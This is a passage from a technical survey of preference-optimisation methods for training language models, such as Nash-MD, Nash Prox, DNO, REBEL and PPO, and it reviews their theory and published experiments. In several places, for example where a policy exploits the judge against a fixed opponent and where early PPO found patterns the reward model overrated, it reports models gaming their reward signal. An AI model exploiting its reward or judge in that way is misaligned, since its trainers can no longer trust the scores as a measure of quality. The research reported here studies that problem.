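and spirals away if the left side is smaller. In rock, paper, scissors a = ½, so η = 0.5 requires β above 0.077. The commonly used β = 0.001 requires η above about 42, which means very small steps. The three groups of raters in the first section produced majorities of only two to one, so a = 1/6, and β = 0.01 would be enough at η = 0.5. In this example any positive β works if the steps are small enough.

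The condition applies only near the equilibrium. Chen and colleagues also prove convergence from any starting point and for any preferences, but in rock, paper, scissors this guarantee requires β above 0.43. For β between 0.08 and 0.43, training is stable near the equilibrium, but the guarantee does not apply.

### Playing against a mixture

Munos and colleagues change the opponent as well. In their algorithm, Nash-MD, the policy competes against a mixture of itself and the reference:

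π_mix ∝ π_t^(η/(β+η)) · π_ref^(β/(β+η))

π_{t+1} ∝ π_mix · exp(win rate against π_mix/(β+η))

The ordinary update with two penalties has the same form, except that its win rates are against π_t. Moving the opponent towards the reference makes the target swing less. Munos and colleagues prove that, with suitably shrinking steps, the current policy's distance from the equilibrium of the penalised game is at most 8/(β²(T+1)) after T updates. Their language-model experiment used β = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, so the bound is about 12.5, which is far too loose to show that a policy is near the equilibrium. In rock, paper, scissors with η = 0.5, the mixture lowers the smallest stable β only from 0.077 to 0.062.

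The policy-gradient version samples one response y from the policy and another, y', from the mixture. It multiplies ∇log π(y|x) by

P(y ≻ y' | x) − ½ − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The trainer samples from the mixture token by token, so both models have to run during generation. The reference's weight in the mixture is a separate setting, where 0 gives self-play and 1 gives a fixed opponent.

Munos and colleagues tested these weights on summaries of Reddit posts. They compared the trained models using PaLM 2, a much larger model than the judge used in training. The table gives win rates, in percent, against a model trained by ordinary RLHF and against the self-play model.

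| Weight of the reference | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9 | – |
| 0.125 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| 0.25 | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| 0.375 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| 0.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| 0.625 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| 0.75 | 28.4 | 31.0 |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8 | 21.1 |

Weights from 0.125 to 0.375 did best, except for 0.25, which did much worse than the weights on either side of it. The gap is larger than the sampling error of about 2.3 points. Variation between training runs seems the most likely explanation, and it could account for part of the lead over self-play too. Munos and colleagues also did not tune the other settings separately for each method. The poor result for a fixed opponent is much clearer. The model trained against one beat that opponent 94% of the time but lost to nearly everything else, perhaps because it learned to exploit the judge in comparisons with that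 opponent.

### Self-play with pairs

Tiapkin and colleagues study plain self-play on a policy with adjustable parameters, which is closer to training a network than updating a table of probabilities. The policy generates two responses, y and y', and the judge returns a verdict p, which is 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses. Write Δ for log(π/π_ref) at y minus the same quantity at y'. The trainer then moves the parameters in the direction

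(∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y'|x)) · (p − ½ − βΔ)

This is the leave-one-out estimate for a group of two, apart from a constant factor, with the KL penalty included.

Online IPO, a method that appears quite different, fits Δ to a target by minimising the squared error

(Δ − (p − ½)/β)²

If the trainer holds the samples fixed and differentiates the regression loss, the gradient is the expression above multiplied by −2/β. Suppose β = 0.1, y wins and Δ = 2. The policy gradient has the weight 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The regression target is 5, so the error is 3, and multiplying it by β also gives 0.3. Earlier work had shown that the two methods agree on average, and Tiapkin and colleagues point out that they agree on every sample, apart from the constant factor and any clipping. So with fresh samples, this regression on pairs is a policy gradient and has the same noise.

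### A best response that moves

To measure progress, Tiapkin and colleagues ask how much better the best possible opponent would do against the policy than the policy does against itself. This gap is zero at the equilibrium. In ordinary optimisation the best achievable value stays fixed, so any improvement in the policy closes the gap. Here the best response changes whenever the policy does, and the gap can widen again. The widening in one update is at most

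½ · (distance the policy moved) · (distance from the policy to its best response)

where the distance between two policies is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities (averaged suitably over prompts). A small β allows a best response far from the policy, so the bound becomes weaker.

Gradient noise is harder to deal with when the best response moves. With a fixed objective, shrinking the learning rate is enough, because the error from noise shrinks with the square of the learning rate. A moving best response adds an error from noise that shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate, so the proof also uses a batch that grows in proportion to the number of updates taken, which reduces the noise itself. For a general family of policies that depend on a prompt, the number of samples needed grows as one over the fourth power of the target error, so halving the error takes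 sixteen times as many samples.

The proof also requires

βm ≥ G²

G limits how much the policy can change when the parameters change by a given amount. The constant m measures how steep the objective is. The squared gradient must be at least 2m times the remaining gap, up to an approximation error. This condition is hard to meet. For a policy with a separate parameter for each response, m shrinks rapidly as β decreases, and the paper's formulas imply that the condition fails for every β up to 1.

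Tiapkin and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the condition is necessary. In their theoretical section, they write that it may be an artefact of the analysis and note that similar algorithms don't need it when the objective is convex. Later they say that the uneven progress of the methods in their experiments demonstrates that it is necessary. That claim is too strong, because a policy can spiral inwards while its gap temporarily rises. In their test on rock, paper, scissors with β = 0.01, the gap also rose at times for the method they designed to avoid the condition.

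The earlier stability calculation also suggests an artefact, at least in this game. With exact gradient steps on three logits, a uniform reference and β = 0.01, the policy settles near the equilibrium if the learning rate is below about 0.7. Any positive β works if the learning rate is small enough. The calculation does not cover policies far from the equilibrium, noisy gradients or large networks.

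A small β can also stall training for a reason unrelated to cycling. The policy rarely generates the responses that would expose its weakness, so it never learns to answer them. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which a standard iterative method makes no real progress until the number of samples is of the order of e^(1/(4β)). This is about 12 at β = 0.1, but about 70 billion at β = 0.01. A policy that has stopped changing may therefore still be far from the equilibrium. Nan and colleagues train a second policy to look for the missing responses, and report consistent gains for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their example is a worst case, so we cannot infer from it how often ordinary training fails in this way.

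### Nash Prox

Tiapkin and colleagues remove the condition on β by adding a second KL penalty, towards an earlier version of the policy called the anchor. The anchor stays fixed while self-play approximately solves the game with both penalties, and the solution then becomes the new anchor. This game is more stable than the original because its total penalty is stronger. Over repeated updates, the anchor's effect on the final result disappears and only the penalty towards the reference remains.

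A heavier anchor makes each inner game easier to solve but slows the outer loop. If the anchor's weight is ten times β, as in the experiments, the guaranteed rate is a cut of about 5% in the policy's distance to the equilibrium each time the anchor is replaced. At that rate, halving the distance takes fourteen replacements.

The practical algorithm, Nash Prox, avoids separate loops. After each gradient step, it moves the anchor's weights a small fraction κ of the way towards the policy's, which approximates an inner loop of 1/κ steps. In synthetic games with 100 possible actions, this gradual movement worked better than replacing the anchor at intervals. A schedule that reduced κ over time did about as well as the best fixed κ and was less sensitive to how it was set.

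For the language-model test, Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on about 80,000 prompts with a 2-billion-parameter judge. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model compared responses to held-out prompts. Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons against Online IPO and 53.4% against Online DPO, with a margin of error of 1.7 points at 99.9% confidence. All three methods beat the starting model more than 93% of the time.

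The evaluation judge compared each pair in both orders, and Tiapkin and colleagues dropped the roughly 40% of comparisons in which its verdict depended on the order. Counting those as ties lowers the two win rates to about 54% and 52%. Tuning also favoured Nash Prox slightly, because it had an extra setting and so more configurations to choose from. The margin of error accounts for variation between prompts but not between training runs.

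The comparison between the two older methods, Online DPO and Online IPO, may be more informative. Online DPO assumes that a single score explains the preferences, and it diverged in the synthetic games. Yet it beat Online IPO 52.8% to 47.2% on the language model. If cycles had been a major obstacle in this training run, we would expect Online IPO to have won. The anchor may therefore help by making training steadier in general, as any limit on step size would.

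Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD and EGPO (which takes a trial step before each real one) because they estimated that each configuration would need around 1,000 GPU-hours. Nash-MD was slow because it samples from the mixture, and EGPO because the available code repeatedly moved the optimiser's data in and out of memory. So we can't tell from this experiment whether an anchor works better than a mixed opponent.

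### Learning at two speeds

In *two-timescale* training, one part of the system learns much faster than another, so the slow part barely changes while the fast part learns. Nash Prox works this way, with a fast policy and a slow anchor. A faithful version of Nash-MD would too, but Munos and colleagues changed the opponent after every gradient step, as described in the first section.

Rosset and colleagues expect training with inner and outer loops to be unstable. Taking more inner steps does not stop the cycling, because it brings the policy closer to the exact update, which itself spirals outwards unless β is large enough for the step size. The results for Nash Prox suggest that a slowly moving anchor can replace a strict inner loop, though it adds one more setting to tune.

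A critic's predictions can also lag behind the correct ones as the policy changes. Suppose the critic corrects a fraction κ of its error at each update, while the correct prediction drifts by d per update. The error then settles at d/κ. In the case of seventy raters against thirty, suppose the first token reveals whether the response is *a* or *b*. As the probability of *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the correct prediction after a first token of *a* falls from 0.60 to 0.52. If this takes 100 updates and the critic corrects 5% of its error each time, its prediction lags by 0.016, which is small compared with the gap of 0.2 between the two responses. The correct prediction for *b* falls by the same amount, so if the critic learns both equally fast, the errors cancel when the two responses are compared.

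A lagging critic does more harm when preferences are cyclic. In the earlier game of rock, paper, scissors, the win rate of scissors rose from 0.40 to 0.60 as the policy changed. A critic that still predicts 0.40 rates scissors as a bad choice when it is now the best one. This error only adds noise if λ = 1 in the advantage formula, but with a smaller λ it can push the policy in the wrong direction.

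The usual precaution is to make the critic learn faster than the policy. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024), another method that aims at last-iterate convergence, lists a critic learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶ in one set of training details, 18 times the policy's rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. No published experiment seems to measure how far a critic lags when a language model trains on win rates. The lag is not always serious, since the control experiments of Swamy and colleagues used algorithms with critics and learned well on a moving win rate. Nash-MD and self-play with pairs have no such lag because they don't use a critic.

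### Refitting the reward model

Refitting the reward model also moves the target, but it changes only the estimate of the raters' preferences, while the preferences themselves stay the same. Refitting helps because the reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy changes. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, notes that the errors appear at high rewards, because the first reward model learned from the starting model's low-scoring responses.

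Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how to refit the reward model. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO for four rounds. At the start of each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters, labelling pairs of the latest policy's responses. A much smaller reward model was trained on these labels, and its scores were used to train the policy. They treated the large model's scores as the true measure of quality.

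With a single round, the true score eventually fell below zero as the policy moved away from its starting point, even though training was still optimizing the small model's reward. After four rounds, the true score stayed positive even at large distances. The reward model improved most when it was trained on the comparisons from all rounds. Using only the latest comparisons, or a sample of constant size, helped less. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the newest, except when the reward models were larger. Most methods gained little after the third round.

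Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from the previous round exploited the reward model again in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model improved. Its responses were no longer random enough for further training to change them. Starting from a point between the original and latest weights worked better than continuing, but did not fix the worst runs.

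These results support part of Rosset and colleagues' complaint, since a policy and a reward model that learn together can get stuck. They also show that a trainer can avoid this by restarting the policy, but must then repeat the policy training in every round. Two features of the experiment limit how far these results apply. Wolf and colleagues used β = 0.0001 and small reward models, which encourages exploitation, and their simulated rater gave each response a single score, so its preferences couldn't be cyclic.

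Munos and colleagues argue that a judge that compares two responses should need less refitting than a reward model. A reward model's score for a response depends on which other responses were in its training data, but the probability that people prefer y to y' does not depend on any other responses. The trainer could therefore keep the judge from one round to the next and only add data. This holds for a perfect judge, but a real one is still likely to be less accurate on unfamiliar responses.

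Huang and colleagues prove that the average policy in self-play still approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T when the judge changes on a schedule, provided that the judge's average distance from its final form shrinks at least that fast. Their language-model experiments, however, lasted three rounds, in which the cyclic part of the judge had weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42. The judge never reached its final form, so the good benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well training works on cyclic preferences at full strength.

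### How often cycles appear in practice

Papers on this subject, including one by Wu and colleagues, often assert that training against a single opponent oscillates, but reports of this happening in language models are hard to find. Several datasets with cyclic preferences are partly artificial. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes one built from ratings of several qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, by changing which quality is compared from one pair to the next to create a cycle. The resulting sets contained only 216 to 363 examples.

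Chen and colleagues used a similar method on HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, comparing each pair among four responses on a randomly chosen quality. After filtering, they had 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 with a strongly consistent order, so about 2% were cyclic even though the method makes cycles more likely. In a simulation with known preferences and no language model, they then applied the update formula repeatedly to these cases. On average, the cyclic ones oscillated more when the steps were larger and the pull towards the fixed reference was weaker.

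The comparisons by Munos and colleagues offer some evidence from trained models. PaLM 2 compared all fourteen of their models with one another, and 90 of the 91 majority preferences fit a single ranking. The exception, the RLHF model's 51.1% to 48.9% win over self-play, creates cycles with the models ranked between the two, but the margin is within sampling error. The win rates are averages over many prompts, so they could hide cycles on individual prompts. They also compare the final models of different runs, whereas circling would show up between successive versions of one model.

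Runs with a few large rounds give only weak evidence for or against cycling. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* reports that general ability rose over four rounds of self-play, while some individual benchmarks fell. The three-round runs of Wu, Sun and colleagues improved steadily against a fixed opponent. But even in rock, paper, scissors, with its extreme preferences, the policy needed about a dozen exact updates to complete a cycle. Weaker cyclic preferences would take longer, and three or four rounds would probably end before the policy returned to its starting point.

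One could test directly whether the policy circles by saving the model at regular intervals and having the judge compare the saved versions on the same prompts. If it does, some early versions should beat later ones that had beaten the versions in between. The test requires more judgements but no further training.

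## Replacing the policy gradient with regression

Rosset and colleagues' alternative, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), holds the reward fixed for a whole round and trains on pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share a partition function, which cancels when the trainer subtracts one response's equation from the other's.

### How Z cancels

Under the exact update, the win rate of any response equals η · log(π\*/π_t) + η log Z. When seventy raters prefer a and thirty prefer b, with η = 0.1 and the policy at even odds, the first term is 0.057 for a and −0.143 for b. Adding η log Z = 0.543 to each gives the win rates, 0.6 and 0.4. The trainer can find the difference between the win rates without knowing Z, because η log Z is the same for both responses and cancels. Subtracting the first terms gives 0.057 − (−0.143) = 0.2, which equals 0.6 − 0.4.

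To turn this into a loss, define the reward gap that the probabilities of a policy π imply:

D = η · [log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − log(π(y'|x)/π_t(y'|x))]

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, fit D to the actual gap by least squares (their η is the inverse of the one used here):

REBEL loss = [D − (r(x,y) − r(x,y'))]²

Rosset and colleagues pass both gaps through the function σ and use the cross-entropy between them:

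DNO loss = −z · log σ(D) − (1 − z) · log(1 − σ(D)), where z = σ(r_t(x,y) − r_t(x,y'))

At the start of a round, π = π_t, so D = 0. Both losses reach their minimum at D = 0.2, where a has probability 0.881. For gaps as small as those between win rates, the two losses also have nearly the same shape, but close to the minimum the DNO loss rises about one-eighth as fast as the REBEL loss.

As with Online IPO, the first gradient step on the REBEL loss is a policy gradient, with the other response's reward as the baseline. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) starts from a squared loss and derives a version of REINFORCE by taking a single gradient step on it. The methods differ only when the trainer takes more than one step on the same pairs.

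### What the trainer gains

Within a round, neither the rewards nor π_t change, so each pair has a fixed target and the trainer can make many updates towards it. There is no critic to train. Gao and colleagues found that, for 2.8-billion-parameter models, REBEL took less time and memory than PPO, or than RLOO with four responses per prompt. The policy generates all of a round's responses at once. In the replication by Tsai and colleagues, generation took three to four hours per round and training took six to eight.

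The responses don't have to come from the current policy. Suppose an older policy gave response a only one time in five. Its samples would bias an uncorrected policy gradient, but the regression target for a pair of a and b is still 0.2. Fewer pairs are useful, though, because two draws from the old policy differ 32% of the time instead of 50%. A stronger model's answer can also serve as one half of a pair, even if the policy would almost never write it.

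The win rates, however, must be current, because r_t measures success against π_t. Gao and colleagues describe a version of REBEL for this case, which compares each response in the pair with the same third response, sampled from the current policy. The regression target is the difference between the two verdicts. This difference is noisy, but least squares fits its average, which equals the difference in win rates. They prove that the average policy approaches the minimax winner if the regression errors are small, but they tested REBEL only with fixed rewards.

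Pairs also complicate the engineering. Training libraries split each batch into smaller pieces to save memory, and they balance the work between processors. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* points out that REBEL's loss interferes with both, because the two responses to a prompt have to be in the same piece.

### What the method assumes

The pairs must cover the responses that matter. If the 70/30 case had a third response, c, so rare that it appeared in no pair, the loss would fix only the ratio of a to b, at about 7.4 to 1. A policy with probabilities of 0.881, 0.119 and almost 0 for a, b and c would have zero loss, but so would one with probabilities of 0.088, 0.012 and 0.9. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example for DPO. In a small simulation in that paper, DPO raised the probability of a response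 from 0.11 to 0.23 even though the response was missing from the data.

If c became common, policy gradient training would soon sample it, and the KL penalty would push its probability back down. With regression, the trainer would not see the increase until the policy generates the next round's responses.

Gao and colleagues express this risk as a number, C, the largest ratio between the probability of a response under the policy one hopes to match and its probability in the data. After T rounds with regression error ε, the best policy so far falls short by at most an amount of the order of

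√(1/T) + √(C · ε)

If the ideal policy always gives a response that makes up one in a thousand of the samples, C is 1,000, and the regression error counts about 32 times as much as it would with perfect coverage.

General preferences require much broader coverage. The data must cover all policies, not just the best one, because a minimax winner has to do well against every opponent. If any distribution over responses counts as a policy, C is at least the number of possible responses, which is 10⁵¹ in the ten-token example. The guarantee is therefore useful only if one restricts the opponents. Gao and colleagues conjecture that a stronger coverage condition is unavoidable for general preferences.

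Rosset and colleagues prove a similar bound for one round of DNO and conclude that the best pairs come from policies close to the current one or its target. So in theory old samples can be used, but fresh ones should work better. Even fresh samples, however, can't include a response that the policy never gives. INPO, which regresses on pairs from its own policy, failed in the worst case that Nan and colleagues constructed.

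DNO and REBEL use the latest policy as the reference for log-ratios, while online DPO usually uses the starting model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proves that on-policy REBEL preserves coverage, and identifies resetting the reference as the difference between REBEL and online DPO. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) warns that resetting maximises reward but does not produce the intended distribution of responses. This is the problem described earlier, in which the policy has no fixed target. A separate penalty for moving away from the starting model fixes it, and Gao and colleagues included one in their summarisation runs.

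The other assumption is that the policy can fit its targets. This also depends on the step size, because a large step (a small η) puts the target far from the current policy. Nan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with INPO at several step sizes, three times each. At the default setting, its Arena-Hard score rose from 36.4% before training to 50.8%. With steps eight times as large and a quarter of the default β, the model scored 17.7%.

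### DNO in theory and in practice

The algorithm that Rosset and colleagues analyse needs the exact win rate of each response, which a trainer doesn't have. Their practical version replaces it in three steps:

1. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo, the teacher, adds one of its own.
2. GPT-4-Turbo reads all six together and scores each from 0 to 6. The trainer forms pairs in which the winner scored at least 5 and the loser at least two points less, or one point less if the policy wrote the winner.
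3. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, −log σ(D), using π_t as the reference. The trainer mixes in some pairs from earlier rounds, a practice called look-back.

The DPO loss is the DNO loss with z set to 1. But win rates lie between 0 and 1, so, as Tsai and colleagues point out, z cannot exceed σ(1), or about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues avoid this limit by multiplying the rewards and η by the same constant, which leaves the exact update unchanged but moves z closer to 1. They keep only pairs with a wide margin so that the constant doesn't have to be too large.

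This argument is weak at the settings they used, which multiply the log-ratios by 0.1 or 0.05. With 0.1, even z = 0.98 corresponds to a change of about 40 in the log-odds, compared with 2 in the example above. At z = 1 the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' log-ratios grows. The number of updates and the learning rate then determine how far the policy moves, so the practical version no longer has the fixed target that motivated the regression.

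It also gives up much of the generality. Scoring the six responses ranks them, and a ranking can't contain a cycle, so each round's pairs for a given prompt agree with a single score, as in ordinary RLHF. A response's score can still depend on the others in the list, so the reward may change between rounds. Tsai and colleagues found signs of this with GPT-4o, whose average score for its own answers fell from 4.86 to 4.26 over three rounds, but each round used different prompts.

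### The original result

In 2024, Rosset and colleagues reported the best AlpacaEval 2.0 result of any model with 7 billion parameters. They trained Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned Mistral model, for six rounds on about 600,000 prompts. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.8% to 33.1%, and its unadjusted win rate from 7.0% to 34.4%. The abstract reports an improvement from 7% to 33%, which compares the unadjusted rate before training with the adjusted rate after it.

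A smaller experiment used about 60,000 prompts for every method. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, in percent.

| Method | Length-adjusted | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.76 | 6.99 |
| Imitating good answers | 11.62 | 7.96 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 19.49 | 18.22 |
| Teacher's answer always preferred | 16.18 | 16.13 |
| DNO, three rounds | 22.59 | 24.97 |
| Same pairs, shuffled, from the starting model | 18.58 | 18.28 |

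The run in the last row used every pair from the three DNO rounds, but in random order. This removed most of DNO's lead over the fixed dataset, much as shuffling the online pairs did in the experiment by Tang and colleagues. Here too, regression worked best on pairs that suited the policy at that point in training.

The gains had side effects. Responses at least doubled in length after the first round, which Rosset and colleagues consider wasted optimisation. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, although the average over six reasoning benchmarks rose slightly.

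### The replication

In November 2026, Tsai and colleagues at the software company Synopsys published a study in which they rebuilt the practical version from its description, with GPT-4o as the teacher, and trained two models for three rounds. Besides the Llama result in the first section, they report that Mistral 7B's length-adjusted score against GPT-4o rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. The average length of its answers also grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters.

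They then removed parts of the method, using the Llama model in a separate set of runs.

| Version | Length-adjusted | Unadjusted | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.90 | 41.77 | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 36.97 | 40.91 | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always preferred | 35.17 | 41.99 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs the teacher won | 37.98 | 38.62 | 4,802 |
| No look-back | 35.00 | 41.61 | 2,489 |

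Each change lowers the adjusted win rate by 6 to 9 points. The run without look-back started from a different checkpoint, and it scored 9.9 points lower than a full run from that checkpoint. The unadjusted rates are much closer together, so the benefit of most components depends on the length adjustment, which Tsai and colleagues did not validate for answers this long.

Other choices had little effect. With 1, 3, 5 or 7 samples per prompt, the adjusted win rate varied by at most 2.1 points, with no trend. Raising the minimum score margin from 1 to 5 cut the number of pairs from about 149,000 to 1,800 but changed the result by at most 2.4 points.

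These are also single runs from 2024, on models that are no longer current. The margin experiment gives an idea of how much the results can vary. It used separate code and scored 37.7% at the standard margin of 2, about six points below the full method in the table. That gap is as large as some of the losses attributed to removing a component.

GPT-4o was the teacher and the judge, and also the opponent in the final comparisons, so part of the gain may come from learning to write like GPT-4o. The Llama model kept 62% of its gain when Llama 3.1 70B did the scoring instead, and the Mistral model kept 82% when Mistral Large did. GPT-4o was still the final judge in both cases.

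### Comparisons with PPO

The replication has no policy-gradient run, but Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts. Both methods used the same reward model, batch size, learning rate and KL weight, and made four passes over each batch. The table gives their percentage win rates against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4 and averaged over three runs.

| Method | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
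|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 42.7 | 53.7 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 |

REBEL led PPO by about three points, roughly twice the spread between runs, though it also moved slightly further from the starting model. The comparison used shared settings rather than tuning each method, and PPO ran with λ = 0.95, although Ahmadian and colleagues had found that λ = 1 worked better. At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL scored 78.1% and PPO 77.6%, but the PPO figure comes from another paper.

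Iterative DPO also regresses on pairs of fresh responses, yet it did worse than PPO. It uses only which response had the higher reward, whereas REBEL also uses the size of the gap. So on this task, using the size of the reward gap mattered more than whether the method was a regression or a policy gradient.

Xu and colleagues reached the opposite ranking after careful work on PPO. In dialogue, PPO's lead over iterative DPO was modest. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 36% of comparisons and iterative DPO's in 28%, with the rest tied. The difference was much larger on programming problems. The table gives the percentage solved by a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model, with five attempts per problem in the APPS rows and ten submissions chosen from 1,000 samples in the CodeContests row.

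| Problems | Before training | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| APPS, interview | 10.1 | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| APPS, competition | 3.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| CodeContests | 15.2 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

A model trained with DPO on a fixed set of programs solved none of the CodeContests problems and often produced meaningless code. This could be because the training pairs cover too few of the outputs the model can produce. The loss constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect program, so both can become less likely while probability moves to text that appears in no pair.

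The comparison may favour PPO, however. Xu and colleagues experimented to find the settings PPO needs, whereas their experiments on DPO mainly varied the data and the starting model. With its initial settings, PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than iterative DPO. The next section covers the changes that improved PPO's result. The two methods also trained on different data. When none of the model's five attempts at an APPS problem was correct, iterative DPO trained on a solution from the dataset, which the model might never have written.

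Lanchantin and colleagues' 2025 comparison of DPO with GRPO and the 2026 results for the Kimi-style regression also do not show that any one method is generally better. Nan and colleagues (2026) compare preference methods with one another and include no PPO run in their main results. None of these experiments trained PPO and a regression method on the same moving win rate, which is the case Rosset and colleagues' argument is about.

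### Loss or data?

Most of the gain in these experiments seems to come from the data. Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO and with REBEL on the same pairs of responses. For each pair, the model generated five responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9% to 44.9% with DPO and to 48.3% with REBEL. Without the adjustment, the win rates were nearly equal, at 41.6% for DPO and 41.8% for REBEL. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 34.0% and REBEL 34.5%.

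Gao and colleagues also cite a result of about 28% for DPO on the dataset's original pairs, whose responses came from other models. Changing the pairs therefore added about 17 points, while changing the loss added at most 3.4. The 17-point gain reflects more than fresh responses, because the labels also changed from GPT-4's ratings to the reward model's.

Even REBEL's small advantage probably does not come from fitting the targets more exactly. In this run, η was 10⁻⁶ in the first round, so a reward gap of 0.01 would require the log-ratios of the two responses to differ by 10,000, far more than the policy could reach. The loss instead gave more weight to pairs with larger reward gaps, while DPO at first weighted every pair equally.

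Learning from comparisons matters. In Rosset and colleagues' smaller experiment, imitating good answers added less than one point to the adjusted win rate, while DPO on a fixed set of pairs added almost nine. But policy gradient methods also learn from comparisons, so this result doesn't favor regression over PPO.

For DNO, the teacher's answers may have contributed more than self-play. When Tsai and colleagues took only one sample per prompt, every new pair compared the policy's response with GPT-4o's rather than with another of its own. The adjusted win rate was 44.9%, slightly higher than the 43.9% with five samples, even though there were only about a tenth as many pairs. DNO therefore worked just as well without using the win rate against the current policy, which it was designed to optimise.

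## Which settings matter, and how much

Rosset and colleagues expect training on a moving reward to need complex tuning. How much tuning a method needs depends on how many settings it has and how sensitive the result is to each. Sensitivity includes both how far the result falls when a setting leaves its best value and whether the same value works on other tasks. *In-Context VLA* (2026), a robotics paper, illustrates the first part. It trained its model using GRPO with a default β of 0.01, and accuracy was fairly flat for β between 0.005 and 0.02 but fell outside that range. A trainer could miss the best β by a factor of two while losing little accuracy. But if the flat region moved with every new task, the trainer would have to search for it again.

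### Counting the runs

A policy gradient without a critic or clipping has at least four settings: the learning rate, β, the number of responses per prompt and the batch size. Trying three values of each in every combination takes 3⁴ = 81 runs. PPO adds the clip range, the number of updates per batch, the critic's learning rate and λ. With these eight settings, the same search takes 6,561 runs. Training on win rates with an anchor can add three more: the number of opponents each response meets, the rate at which the anchor follows the policy, and the interval between updates of the opponent. Searching all eleven settings this way would take 177,147 runs.

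In practice, trainers search far less. Testing two alternatives to each default, one setting at a time, takes only 23 runs for eleven settings. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends changing one setting per run. This makes failures easier to diagnose, but it can miss good combinations. For example, a larger batch may look worse only because it needs a higher learning rate.

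Even a careful study covers only a small part of the possible combinations of settings. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) varies the learning rate, β, random seed, starting model and clip bound in 18 runs, but testing every combination of just two values of each would take 32.

### The Google benchmark

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, searched more widely than most studies. The team, mainly at Google, made over 3,500 training runs with 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. The paper gives the number of algorithms as 16 in one place and 17 in another, and its table of win rates lists 18. The runs covered summarization, scored by either a reward model or fixed rules, and dialogue, scored by a reward model.

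For each algorithm, the grid had three learning rates (10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵), three KL weights (0.05, 0.1 and 0.3) and three values of an algorithm-specific setting (group size for GRPO, sampling temperature for PPO). The best runs mostly used low learning rates. Spangher and colleagues report that low KL weights also tended to do best. They suggest that a low learning rate and a high KL weight together constrain the model too much, so a trainer should use one or the other.

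The evidence for low learning rates is incomplete. Of the 48 best learning rates the paper lists, 33 are 10⁻⁷, the lowest value in the grid, so a lower rate might have done better. Another nine are 5 × 10⁻⁷, which isn't in the stated grid. Covering that grid for 17 algorithms would take only about 1,400 runs, so the team must have repeated runs or tried values that the paper doesn't describe.

The policy-gradient methods usually did best with a low KL weight. For actor-critic, PPO, GRPO and two versions of REINFORCE, nine of the 15 best weights were 0.05 and only one was 0.3. This preference does not hold across all the algorithms, where the best weight was 0.05 in 17 cases, 0.1 in 16 and 0.3 in 15. The paper lists only the winning settings, so we can't tell from it whether small steps and a strong penalty are harmful together, or how quickly results worsened away from the best values.

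The ranking of algorithms is also uncertain. Spangher and colleagues compared each trained model with its starting model on 200 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 3.5 points. They put the judge's accuracy at 70%, so if its mistakes are random, a true difference of ten points appears as only four. On summaries, the larger of two judges preferred GRPO's model to the starting model 75% of the time and PPO's 58%. That gap is too large to be sampling error, but sampling error could easily explain the differences among the top five methods, which scored 68% to 75%.

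### What kept early PPO runs from collapsing

In earlier work, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested the parts of PPO one by one on a 7-billion-parameter model to find which were needed to train a language model at all. With plain PPO, the reward kept rising and the training loss converged, but people and GPT-4 judged the responses to be getting worse. The policy had found a few patterns that the reward model overrated.

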